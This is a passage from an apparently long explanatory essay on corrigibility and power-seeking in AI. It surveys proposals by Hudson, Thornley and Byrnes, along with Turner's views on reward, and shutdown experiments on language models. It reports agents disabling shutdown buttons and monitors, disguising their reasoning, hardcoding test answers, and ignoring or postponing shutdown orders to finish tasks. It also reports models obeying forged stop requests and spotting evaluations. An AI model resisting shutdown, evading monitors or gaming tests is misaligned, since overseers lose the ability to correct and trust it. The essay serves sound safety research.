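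In Hudson's first experiment, reaching the target is worth 32, the original γ is 0.95, δ is 8, and the tile triggers a request 90 per cent of the time. Suppose, using invented figures, that the direct route takes 5 steps and the route past the button takes 9.

| The agent's choice | Value under the original goal | Value under the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 24.8 | 24.8 |
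| Direct route, accept | 2.5 | 32.8 |
| Button first, refuse | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Button first, accept | 20.2 | 28.2 |

The agent takes the direct route under both goals, but it refuses to shut down under the original goal and accepts under the transformed one. The detour to press the button now only wastes time, because the prediction is already based on the agent refusing every request. The agent also has no reason to trigger a request, because it earns the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request comes. The designers therefore don't have to work out what a shutdown should be worth, which was the difficulty with the simplest combination that Soares and colleagues considered.

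Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. Until the first request arrives, the transformed agent achieves G as well as an agent that pursues G directly. This comparison assumes that an action's effects don't depend on the agent's goal. The method also requires every other way of blocking an update to leave the agent at least slightly worse off. For example, the agent might press the button if doing so took no time.

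### Why the no-go result does not rule this out

Nayebi's no-go result is compatible with a corrigible version of nearly any goal, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two make different assumptions about when reward counts. Nayebi's agent adds up the rewards that follow its actions, with a discount factor γ above 0, while Hudson's agent considers only the reward it gets for selecting an action.

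In Nayebi's proof, the agent resists shutdown because staying on brings more reward later. Hudson's agent gives no weight to later reward. It still plans ahead for its task, because Q_G predicts the long-term results of each action, but the prediction is the same whether the agent accepts or refuses updates.

Setting γ to 0 would not by itself stop the agent from forging its reward. In Nayebi's proof, the forgery is worth r/(1 − γ), where r is the forged reward per step. With γ at 0 this is still r, which exceeds any genuine reward. Hudson blocks this by giving the reward before the agent acts, so a forgery comes too late to change the reward for that step. Hudson proves that this works even if the agent has mistakenly come to value the reward itself, as long as it cares only about the current step. If training produced an agent that cared about its total reward over time, Nayebi's argument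 would apply again. Hudson thinks short-sightedness is a reasonable default assumption but says that nobody can be certain of it.

### What the transformation leaves alone

Hudson's method does not discourage an agent from gaining power to pursue its task. In the workshop, the transformation adds the same bonus to expanding as to making widgets at the bench, so the robot still takes the plant. The robot would accept an order to give the plant back if someone sent it in time.

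The agent may also block correction by accident. If the fastest route to the target runs through the cable that carries shutdown requests, the transformed agent has no reason to go around it. Hudson acknowledges that an agent could block correction this way, and that an agent that accepts updates could do great damage before anyone sends an update. The paper suggests clarifying the incentives for cautious behaviour and cites AUP as an example, which brings back the problem of writing the penalty.

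To handle subagents, Hudson first subtracts a penalty from the value of any action that creates an incorrigible agent. The penalty is larger than the range of Q_G. This assumes a known list of such actions. Hudson suggests that in the short term the list could consist roughly of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal, but that list might not include building Armstrong's second robot.

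### Hudson's experiments

Hudson trained each agent design 64 times in a gridworld with two shutdown tiles, one for official requests and one for unofficial ones. When the official tile was active, transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89 to 92 per cent of runs, about as often as the tile triggered a request. Ordinary agents accepted in 6 to 8 per cent. Agents that had no option to refuse hardly ever shut down, because 63 to 80 per cent of them first pressed the button that disabled the official tile. When no official request could arrive, all the transformed agents reached the target.

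The other designs may have done badly partly because their training was short. Some agents could get a reward of 128 for accepting a shutdown and 32 for reaching the target, yet they accepted in only 9 per cent of runs. An agent that had learned to maximise its reward would have accepted far more often.

In a second gridworld, agents picked fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made the agent leave unripe fruit alone from then on. Transformed agents accepted the update in 95 to 98 per cent of cases, compared with about 5 per cent for ordinary agents. Agents that couldn't refuse the update learned to avoid supervision. Where fruit was most plentiful, they picked an average of 5.2 unripe fruits while unsupervised and only 0.3 while supervised. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well as the transformation there, but the acceptance rate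 fell to 74 per cent where fruit was scarce.

Hudson also tested three language models on 64 coding problems that nobody can solve without cheating. He told the models to cheat and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it detected cheating. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so 73 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent under a prompt based on the transformation. But this prompt included an instruction to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so the result mainly shows that the models follow instructions. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from 17 per cent to almost none, which is a little more informative because the new prompt didn't forbid disguise. The models still cheated about 92 per cent of the time, as expected, because the method leaves the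 original goal in place.

### No preference about how long to run

Thornley's proposal goes further from the usual form of an objective, because it gives up the complete ranking of outcomes. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown, a trajectory. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories" and has two parts:

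1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Under Thornley's definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. No utility function can represent POST, because making one life better never makes the agent prefer it to a life of a different length. This is a preferential gap like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, except that no improvement, however large, can close it.

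Thornley argues that such an agent would not choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown, because a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Every length has some probability whether the agent allows shutdown or resists, so it chooses between two lotteries that cover the same lengths. Thornley adds the condition that a competent agent with no preference between several outcomes should not give anything up to make one of them more likely. If you would happily let a wheel choose your ice cream, you have no reason to bribe the seller to rig it. Together with POST, extended from trajectories to lotteries, this condition implies what Thornley calls *Neutrality*, which means that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between longer and shorter runs.

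Suppose a badly designed agent cares only about paperclips, and people want to switch it off. It can let them, or give up one paperclip now to resist.

| The agent runs for | If it allows shutdown | If it resists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 paperclip (90 per cent likely) | 0 paperclips (10 per cent likely) |
| 2 steps | 3 paperclips (10 per cent likely) | 2 paperclips (90 per cent likely) |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown, because resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing it yields 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown is better whether the agent runs for one step or two, so it allows shutdown.

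The designers don't have to tell this agent anything about human values. Thornley points out that an aversion to resisting shutdown would be more complicated than it sounds, because whether an action counts as resistance depends on what people want. Manipulating the user to avoid shutdown should count, for example, but pleasing the user should not, since that is the agent's job. POST refers only to the lengths of the agent's possible lives, so it may be as short as a power penalty was supposed to be.

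The proof assumes that the agent always gives something up by resisting. If resisting secured extra steel, so that the agent made 2 paperclips in the first step instead of none, resisting would be better at both lengths and the neutral agent would resist. Thornley's agent can also seek power for other reasons. In a single step, the workshop robot makes 1 widget if it stays at the bench and none if it expands, but over 22 steps it makes 22 at the bench and 63 by expanding. Neutrality alone does not determine which option the robot chooses, and an agent that gives enough weight to long lives will expand.

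To settle such choices, Thornley argues for a stronger condition, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length is. Hudson objects that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. With one step left, it might order steel for next year instead of handing over its notes. Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain they cannot affect their chance of dying at any moment, and argues that it can still be useful. This reply addresses the worry about ordinary work better than the worry about the agent's behaviour once a shutdown is almost certain.

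Thornley expects the gaps in the agent's preferences to last, because the agent can avoid bad trades without filling those gaps, as in the example of the egg and the album. He sets aside the other parts of corrigibility, such as accepting a new goal and building only subagents that accept shutdown.

To train such agents, Thornley proposes giving them less reward when they keep choosing lives of the same length, while preventing them from seeing or remembering which lengths they chose before. Their best policy is then to vary the length at random. He reports that he and his co-authors found this worked well with simple reinforcement learning agents. That supports the claim that POST can be trained, but such agents are too simple to test whether POST survives in an agent that understands shutdown.

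### Compensation, and shutdown as a goal

Koen Holtman's 2020 proposal is closer to Armstrong's utility indifference. As Hudson describes it, Holtman adds a term to the utility function that cancels the expected effect of a goal update.

Hudson objects that this works only in models where the world the agent acts on doesn't include the agent itself or the update signals. That assumption may be close enough to true for a controller on an isolated machine, but not for an agent that can open the files containing its own program.

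*Shutdown-seeking AI*, by Goldstein and Robinson, proposes an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. People can get work out of it by letting it shut down once it has finished a task. It has no lasting use for power, because it wants to shut down as soon as it can. The agent might do harm to get itself switched off. Goldstein and Robinson answer this worry in part by arguing that the goal works as a tripwire, since an agent that becomes able to escape its restrictions will use that ability to switch itself off. This is reassuring about agents that can reach their own switch, but one that can't reach it and can frighten people into switching it off is still dangerous. The wording of the goal matters too, because an agent that wanted to *stay* off would have a reason to prevent anyone from restarting it.

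### Learned concepts and human power

Byrnes wants the agent to judge whole plans. It would learn a concept of humans remaining in control and score each plan on both the task and how well it fits that concept. Suppose staying at the bench scores 0.3 for widgets and 0.9 for control, while taking over the plant scores 0.9 for widgets and 0.1 for control. If the agent multiplies the two scores, it stays at the bench, because that plan gets 0.27 and taking over the plant gets 0.09.

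The planner may, however, find plans that the learned concept wrongly approves. Suppose the concept makes this mistake with one takeover plan in a thousand. A planner that considers ten takeover plans has about a 1 per cent chance of finding a mistake, but one that considers 10,000 will find ten on average. Since takeovers yield more widgets, it will choose one of the wrongly approved plans. Premise 2 therefore applies to a learned formula as well as a written one.

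Byrnes can reply that a plan to corrupt the concept would score badly for control, since the agent judges that plan with the concept it has now. This works against deliberate tampering, but the planner in the example only selects a plan that the concept already scores incorrectly. Designers could have the agent reject any plan that is unfamiliar or to which the concept doesn't clearly apply, though it would then lose some good plans. That would help with mistakes about strange plans but not with mistakes the agent makes confidently. Byrnes's proposal is a sketch, without proofs or experiments.

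*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, by Heitzig and Potham, rewards human power, reversing the sign of the original proposal. Its measure covers many possible human goals, allows for people's limited rationality, and favours an even distribution of power. If one option gives two people powers of 4 and 4, and another gives them 9 and 0, a plain sum ranks the second option higher. Adding the square roots instead, one simple way to favour equality, gives 4 for the first option and 3 for the second.

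The measure does not directly limit the system's own power, so a robot that took the plant but obeyed people could still score well. Heitzig and Potham's main safeguard against flaws in the measure is that the system doesn't always choose the highest-scoring option. This makes it less likely to choose an option that scores well only because of a flaw, but the probability also depends on how many such options there are.

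### Which proposals keep a utility function

| Proposal | Does the agent maximise one number? | Does that number depend only on the end state? |
|---|---|---|
| Nayebi's ranked objectives | yes, as a weighted sum | no, it scores asking and telling the truth |
| Hudson's transformation | yes | no, it scores each choice when the agent makes it |
| Thornley's POST | no single number covers lives of different lengths | no |
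| Holtman's correction term | yes | no, it depends on whether an update happened |
| Shutdown as the only goal | yes | it can |
| Byrnes's plan-scorer | yes, for each plan | no, it scores the whole course of events |
| Human power | yes | no, it scores what people can do along the way |

Most of these proposals keep some kind of utility function, so maximising a number is not in itself what makes it hard to get an agent to accept correction. Hudson's transformation is the clearest evidence that much of the difficulty comes from defining utility over end states. The transformed agent still maximises a reward that includes a long-term prediction about the task, but it has no reason to prevent or cause an update. Hudson also proves that if an agent has enough different actions available, a goal can make it accept interruption partway through an action only if the reward depends on the current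 state and the chosen action, and not on what follows.

The goal of an agent that only wants to be shut down can be written as a ranking of end states. Such an agent accepts shutdown only because it wants it, which is the half of Turner's dilemma that leads the agent to manipulate people into shutting it down.

Thornley gives up the single utility function, but perhaps less completely than it seems. Under his stronger condition, a competent agent behaves like an ordinary maximiser that is certain it cannot affect when it will be shut down. The gap in its preferences works like a fixed false belief on that one point, and the agent otherwise pursues its goal as usual. For the original proposal, the main limitation of both Hudson's and Thornley's designs is that they reduce the agent's reasons to resist being stopped, but a robot built on either may still take over the plant to make more widgets.

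## Whether the argument applies to trained AI systems

The argument against a power penalty is about agents that maximise a function someone wrote, but nobody writes a utility function for a language model. Developers first pretrain the model, which means training it to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of human writing. Then they have it attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust its billions of internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reward function may score the attempts, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests, but it is part of the training process and the finished model doesn't use it.

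A theorem about agents that maximise reward applies to trained models only if training makes them pursue what the reward function scores. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) acknowledges this in a footnote. It assumes that reward functions describe a trained agent's goals reasonably well, and says this is sometimes roughly true, as in chess.

### What reward does to a trained system

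By 2022 Turner thought the assumption was usually wrong. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the training algorithm strengthen whatever in the robot led to that action, such as a link between seeing rubbish and reaching for it. The robot ends up with tidying habits, and perhaps a goal of having things tidy. If it later learns about the button, it can work out that pressing the button would train it to press the button more. That wouldn't get any rubbish into the bin, so a robot that wants tidiness has no reason to do it. A person can likewise know that cocaine would be intensely rewarding and avoid it for that reason.

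Some learning algorithms provably find the policy with the most reward eventually, but only if the agent explores thoroughly enough. Outside a simulation, a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. Turner limited his claim to methods that make rewarded actions more likely without having the system plan for reward. He accepted that an agent built to search explicitly for reward would pursue it.

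He then added notices to his earlier posts. The post on rewards built from features, such as dots eaten in Pac-Man, now begins with a warning that treating reward functions as specifying goals is a misconception. His note that the corrigibility proof is irrelevant to alignment is based on the same view.

Researchers have since caught language models cheating on programming tasks, for example by writing the expected test answers into the code. Some people concluded that models pursue reward after all. Turner replied in 2025 that finding an unintended way to pass a test is different from pursuing the reward itself and skipping the task to get it. When researchers at Anthropic gave Claude chances to rewrite its own reward function, it did so in well under 1 per cent of trials. But Turner also came to think it more likely that reward could become a goal, because a language model is trained on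 text about reward, and about AI systems obsessed with it, before anyone starts rewarding it.

In the discussion of *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, one commenter doubted that models are much safer for wanting to solve the task rather than wanting reward. The commenter argued that some models seem to want to solve "the task" but count tampering with the tests as solving it, which is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. If later models want to solve the task by any means, they could be dangerous for much the same reasons as models that want reward, though the commenter wasn't sure that this trend would continue. The objection is a good one when applied to power-seeking, because a system determined to make tests pass would benefit from controlling the tests, the computer they run on and the people who might intervene, whether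 or not it cares about reward.

### What remains of the case

Turner still thinks that the power-seeking theorems are informative about the goals an agent uses in its own planning. The argument therefore depends on whether training produces a system that plans towards distant outcomes. Such a system would usually benefit from keeping its options open, however it acquired its goal. It wouldn't have to plan perfectly, since Turner and Tadepalli's results on retargetable agents don't assume optimality. One of Turner's colleagues pointed out that even the tidying robot, which doesn't care about reward, would probably try to control the button so that nobody could train it to pursue a different goal.

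If Turner is right about reward, a power penalty used in training discourages some habits, but the trained agent does not search the formula for gaps. Turner and colleagues used AUP this way to train their SafeLife agents, which broke fewer things. On this view, elaborate loopholes matter less, because an untrained agent is very unlikely to stumble on a trick like Armstrong's subagent that deliberately wastes a step, so training is unlikely to reinforce it. Simple loopholes matter as much as before, because training strengthens whatever scores well, including behaviour that gains power in a way the formula doesn't measure.

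The penalty also doesn't determine what the agent will do in situations that training never included. Suppose the designers train the workshop robot for 10,000 episodes in which it can gain access to the plant only through the "expand" action, and they penalise that action every time. The robot learns to avoid it. Whether the robot would also avoid leasing the plant by e-mail depends on how it generalises, and the designers can't work that out from the formula.

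On AXRP in 2021, Turner had already called this kind of problem more pressing than finding the right objective. He gave the example of an agent meant to try to see red forever. He thought people knew how to specify that goal using a webcam, but that training on it might produce an agent that did something else. A perfect formula for power could fail in the same way. This gap between reward and goals makes it less certain both that a flawed penalty would end in catastrophe and that a flawless one would prevent it.

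### Why Byrnes expects written rewards to matter again

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, argued that today's language models are falsely reassuring about later systems. He thinks they mostly seem nice because pretraining turns observations of people directly into behaviour. If a person would write a certain word next, the model learns to write that word too, which doesn't require a desire to imitate.

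Byrnes illustrated this with guesses about how likely a model is to produce a difficult mathematical proof. The probability might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1 per cent after pretraining, 1 per cent after training on human or AI ratings, and 30 per cent after training on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining accounts for about 156 of the 164 doublings in probability, or 95 per cent, though Byrnes gives the figure as 99 per cent. On either figure, reward mostly selects among patterns that the model picked up from human writing.

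Byrnes worries more about training on checkable answers, because it selects for success by any means. He thinks this training increases the share of behaviour that is nice only when being nice helps the system succeed, and that people should worry more about deception if developers greatly expand it.

Byrnes expects the most dangerous AI systems to be of a kind nobody has invented yet. They would learn their behaviour through reward, plan using a model of the world, and keep learning while in use. Their source code would need a reward function, and he says nobody knows what that function should be. A mistake in it would matter much more than it does for a language model, because the reward would build the system's motives from scratch.

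Developers might use a second model, trained to recognise behaviour that people judge good or bad, to supply the reward. Byrnes replies that this works for language models because developers keep the reward's influence weak. When they optimise strongly for such a judge's approval, the language model finds outputs that the judge wrongly rates highly, and these may be as harmless as one repeated word. A much better planner might instead find an effective plan that the judge wrongly rates highly. The judge also can't distinguish a system that avoids doing bad things from one that avoids getting caught. Byrnes forecasts that the problem of writing a safe objective will return with future systems, but he has no such system to test.

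### Whether capable systems will care only about the future

Byrnes expects a superintelligent system to care somewhat about distant outcomes, because such preferences help it achieve ambitious things. He thinks it could also have other preferences, such as the one he proposed earlier, that people remain in control throughout. He considers three arguments that only preferences about the future would survive.

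One argument is that systems that care only about future outcomes might defeat the rest in competition. Byrnes answers that a system with mixed preferences could still be capable enough to stop anyone from building a rival. He imagines a million fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, who, like all humans, cared about more than future outcomes. This may answer the argument, but it does little to reassure anyone who wants to limit power, because the system escapes competition by taking control.

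Another argument is that preferences also compete within a single mind, and that those about the future might crowd out the others as the system reflects. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong, though he is unsure. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend applies all their intelligence to being one, and doesn't treat friendship as a rule to get around.

Byrnes takes the argument from training more seriously. Training favours systems that earn more reward, and the one that earns the most might be a system whose only goal is the rewarded outcome. Byrnes finds this frightening for reward functions that depend only on outward behaviour. He hopes to find others that work more like the source of human compassion, but says the science of such functions is underdeveloped.

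In the online discussion that followed, one critic gave a better version of the argument about reflection. An AI that wants more people to be alive will build a successor that wants this too, but an AI that objects to personally committing murder might build a successor without that objection. The critic compared the second AI to a person who is disgusted by insects but happy for someone else to pick them up. Byrnes answered that wanting people to stay in control continuously is a wish about the world, not about who does what, so an AI with that wish has good reason to pass it on, even though the wish isn't only about the distant future. The critic agreed that such goals would be stable.

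Another participant defended personal commitments such as integrity, arguing that a person of integrity who was told to build an honest successor would try to do so or admit to being the wrong person for the job. The critic agreed but said this assumed that the person already had firm commitments, and that nobody knows how to build those into an AI so that they last as it learns, becomes more capable and finds new options. The defender thought careful testing could largely settle whether a system had the right commitments, unless it was scheming to hide its real ones.

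A third participant wanted Byrnes to write down the utility function over histories he had in mind. It's easy to say that a suitable function exists, but writing it down might show that it is very complicated and so unlikely to emerge from training. Byrnes conceded that he had no such function to offer.

Most participants accepted that an advanced AI could have preferences about more than the future, but they disagreed about whether anyone could give it the right ones and make them last. None of them had experimental results from systems capable enough to settle this.

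### Limits on power written in prose

Developers now state many of their limits on AI power in ordinary language. Anthropic, for example, uses a long prose constitution in training Claude, which it rewrote in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to gain power in unauthorised ways or undermine people's ability to correct AI systems or shut them down, though Claude may object openly. Anthropic also gives its reasons, so that Claude can apply the requests to cases the constitution doesn't list.

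Prose does solve part of the problem, because it lets designers use a concept without defining it. Shah had asked whether a factory manager who mustn't increase capacity may repair a machine or switch to a better steel. The designers of a formula have to settle every such case through its definitions. A language model can usually give a sensible answer from the instruction alone, because it has learned from many examples how people use words like "capacity" and "authorised".

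However, a document doesn't change a model until someone trains the model on it. If people or another model judge how well each response fits the document, their judgements become the reward, and the difficulty Byrnes described comes back. Training then reinforces a response that only looks compliant to the judge as strongly as one that complies. Byrnes describes training with a constitution as favouring some of the patterns a model learned in pretraining over others. If so, it should work best in situations like those people have often written about, and they have written much less about how a mind that can be copied should respond to an order to switch off.

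Stating limits on power-seeking in prose spares designers from defining power, but they then depend on how the model interprets those limits and how well training makes it act on that interpretation. The model also has to weigh each limit against its task, and it may do this badly even when the wording is clear. For systems that resemble today's language models, this looks like a good tradeoff because developers can test for misreadings and correct them. Written limits would help much less with the systems that Byrnes expects, because those systems would not get their motives from human writing.

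### Shutdown tests on language models

Schlatter and colleagues, whose study Thorstad examined, put the shutdown mechanism inside the models' working environment, where the models could tamper with it. *ShutdownMod* (2026), by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, examined the simpler question of whether models stop work when someone tells them to.

Researchers took recordings of AI agents at work, cut each one off at a random point, inserted a shutdown request and observed how a model responded. The recordings came from two sets of test problems, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding assistants. The six requests included a plain order to stop, a report of an emergency elsewhere and a warning that the agent had used 95 per cent of its budget. Seven models, 50 tasks from each source and ten cuts for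 each task and request gave 63,000 tests.

A model may have good reason to ignore such a message, because attackers can plant forged instructions in the material an agent reads. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the models check whether a trusted operator had signed the request. With this check, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The researchers also ran the two sets of test problems without the check, and on Terminal-Bench they planted forged requests in files and query results. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results.

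| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped for a forged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

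Without a signature check, Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests to stop, but it also ignored all but one of the forgeries. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always stopped, even when an attacker could have written the order. A low rate of non-compliance may therefore partly reflect gullibility. The signature check probably isn't the only cause of the difference between the two conditions, because the models that had it were also told that stopping was an available action.

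Doubt about the sender explains only some of the non-compliance. On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had verified that the signature was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown but asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. In another, it received the budget warning, which ended with a clear order to stop immediately, but it treated the order as a reason to hurry and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

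These results show that a trained model sometimes continues its task despite a clear order to stop, but not that it wants to survive or has a utility function over future outcomes. A model might continue because it wants to finish, because it distrusts the message, or because it has a habit of following one programming step with the next. Biyani and colleagues note that a model's stated reasons do not establish its motives, and more than half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason. In 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone, so some of the apparent resistance may be clumsy use of the controls.

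The pattern fits a wish to finish the task somewhat better than a wish to survive. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of the recordings to 1.2 per cent near the end, when more of the work was complete. In all three sources, it was lowest when the model was told that the task had been cancelled, which removed the reason to finish. This evidence is weak, because the cancellation message didn't include an explicit instruction to shut down, and on Terminal-Bench non-compliance fell towards the end. Under the theory, an agent without a survival instinct can still resist shutdown because it wants to finish an ordinary task.

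Good behaviour in these tests is weak evidence about a model's goals too, because the model may recognise a test and behave accordingly. Two other language models rated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average score was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but only 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from real use. The rate of non-compliance on SWE-chat was between the rates on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, so there is no clear sign that the tested models complied only when a test was obvious, although the tests also differed in other ways.

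Biyani and colleagues tested only goals that the models received as part of their task, so a model with a harmful goal left over from training might behave differently. A model that persuaded its operator never to send a shutdown request would also get a perfect score. Biyani and colleagues suggest testing models deliberately trained to have bad goals, and letting agents influence whether anyone sends the request. The second test would come closer to the behavior a power penalty is meant to prevent, because the agent could act in advance to keep people from stopping it.
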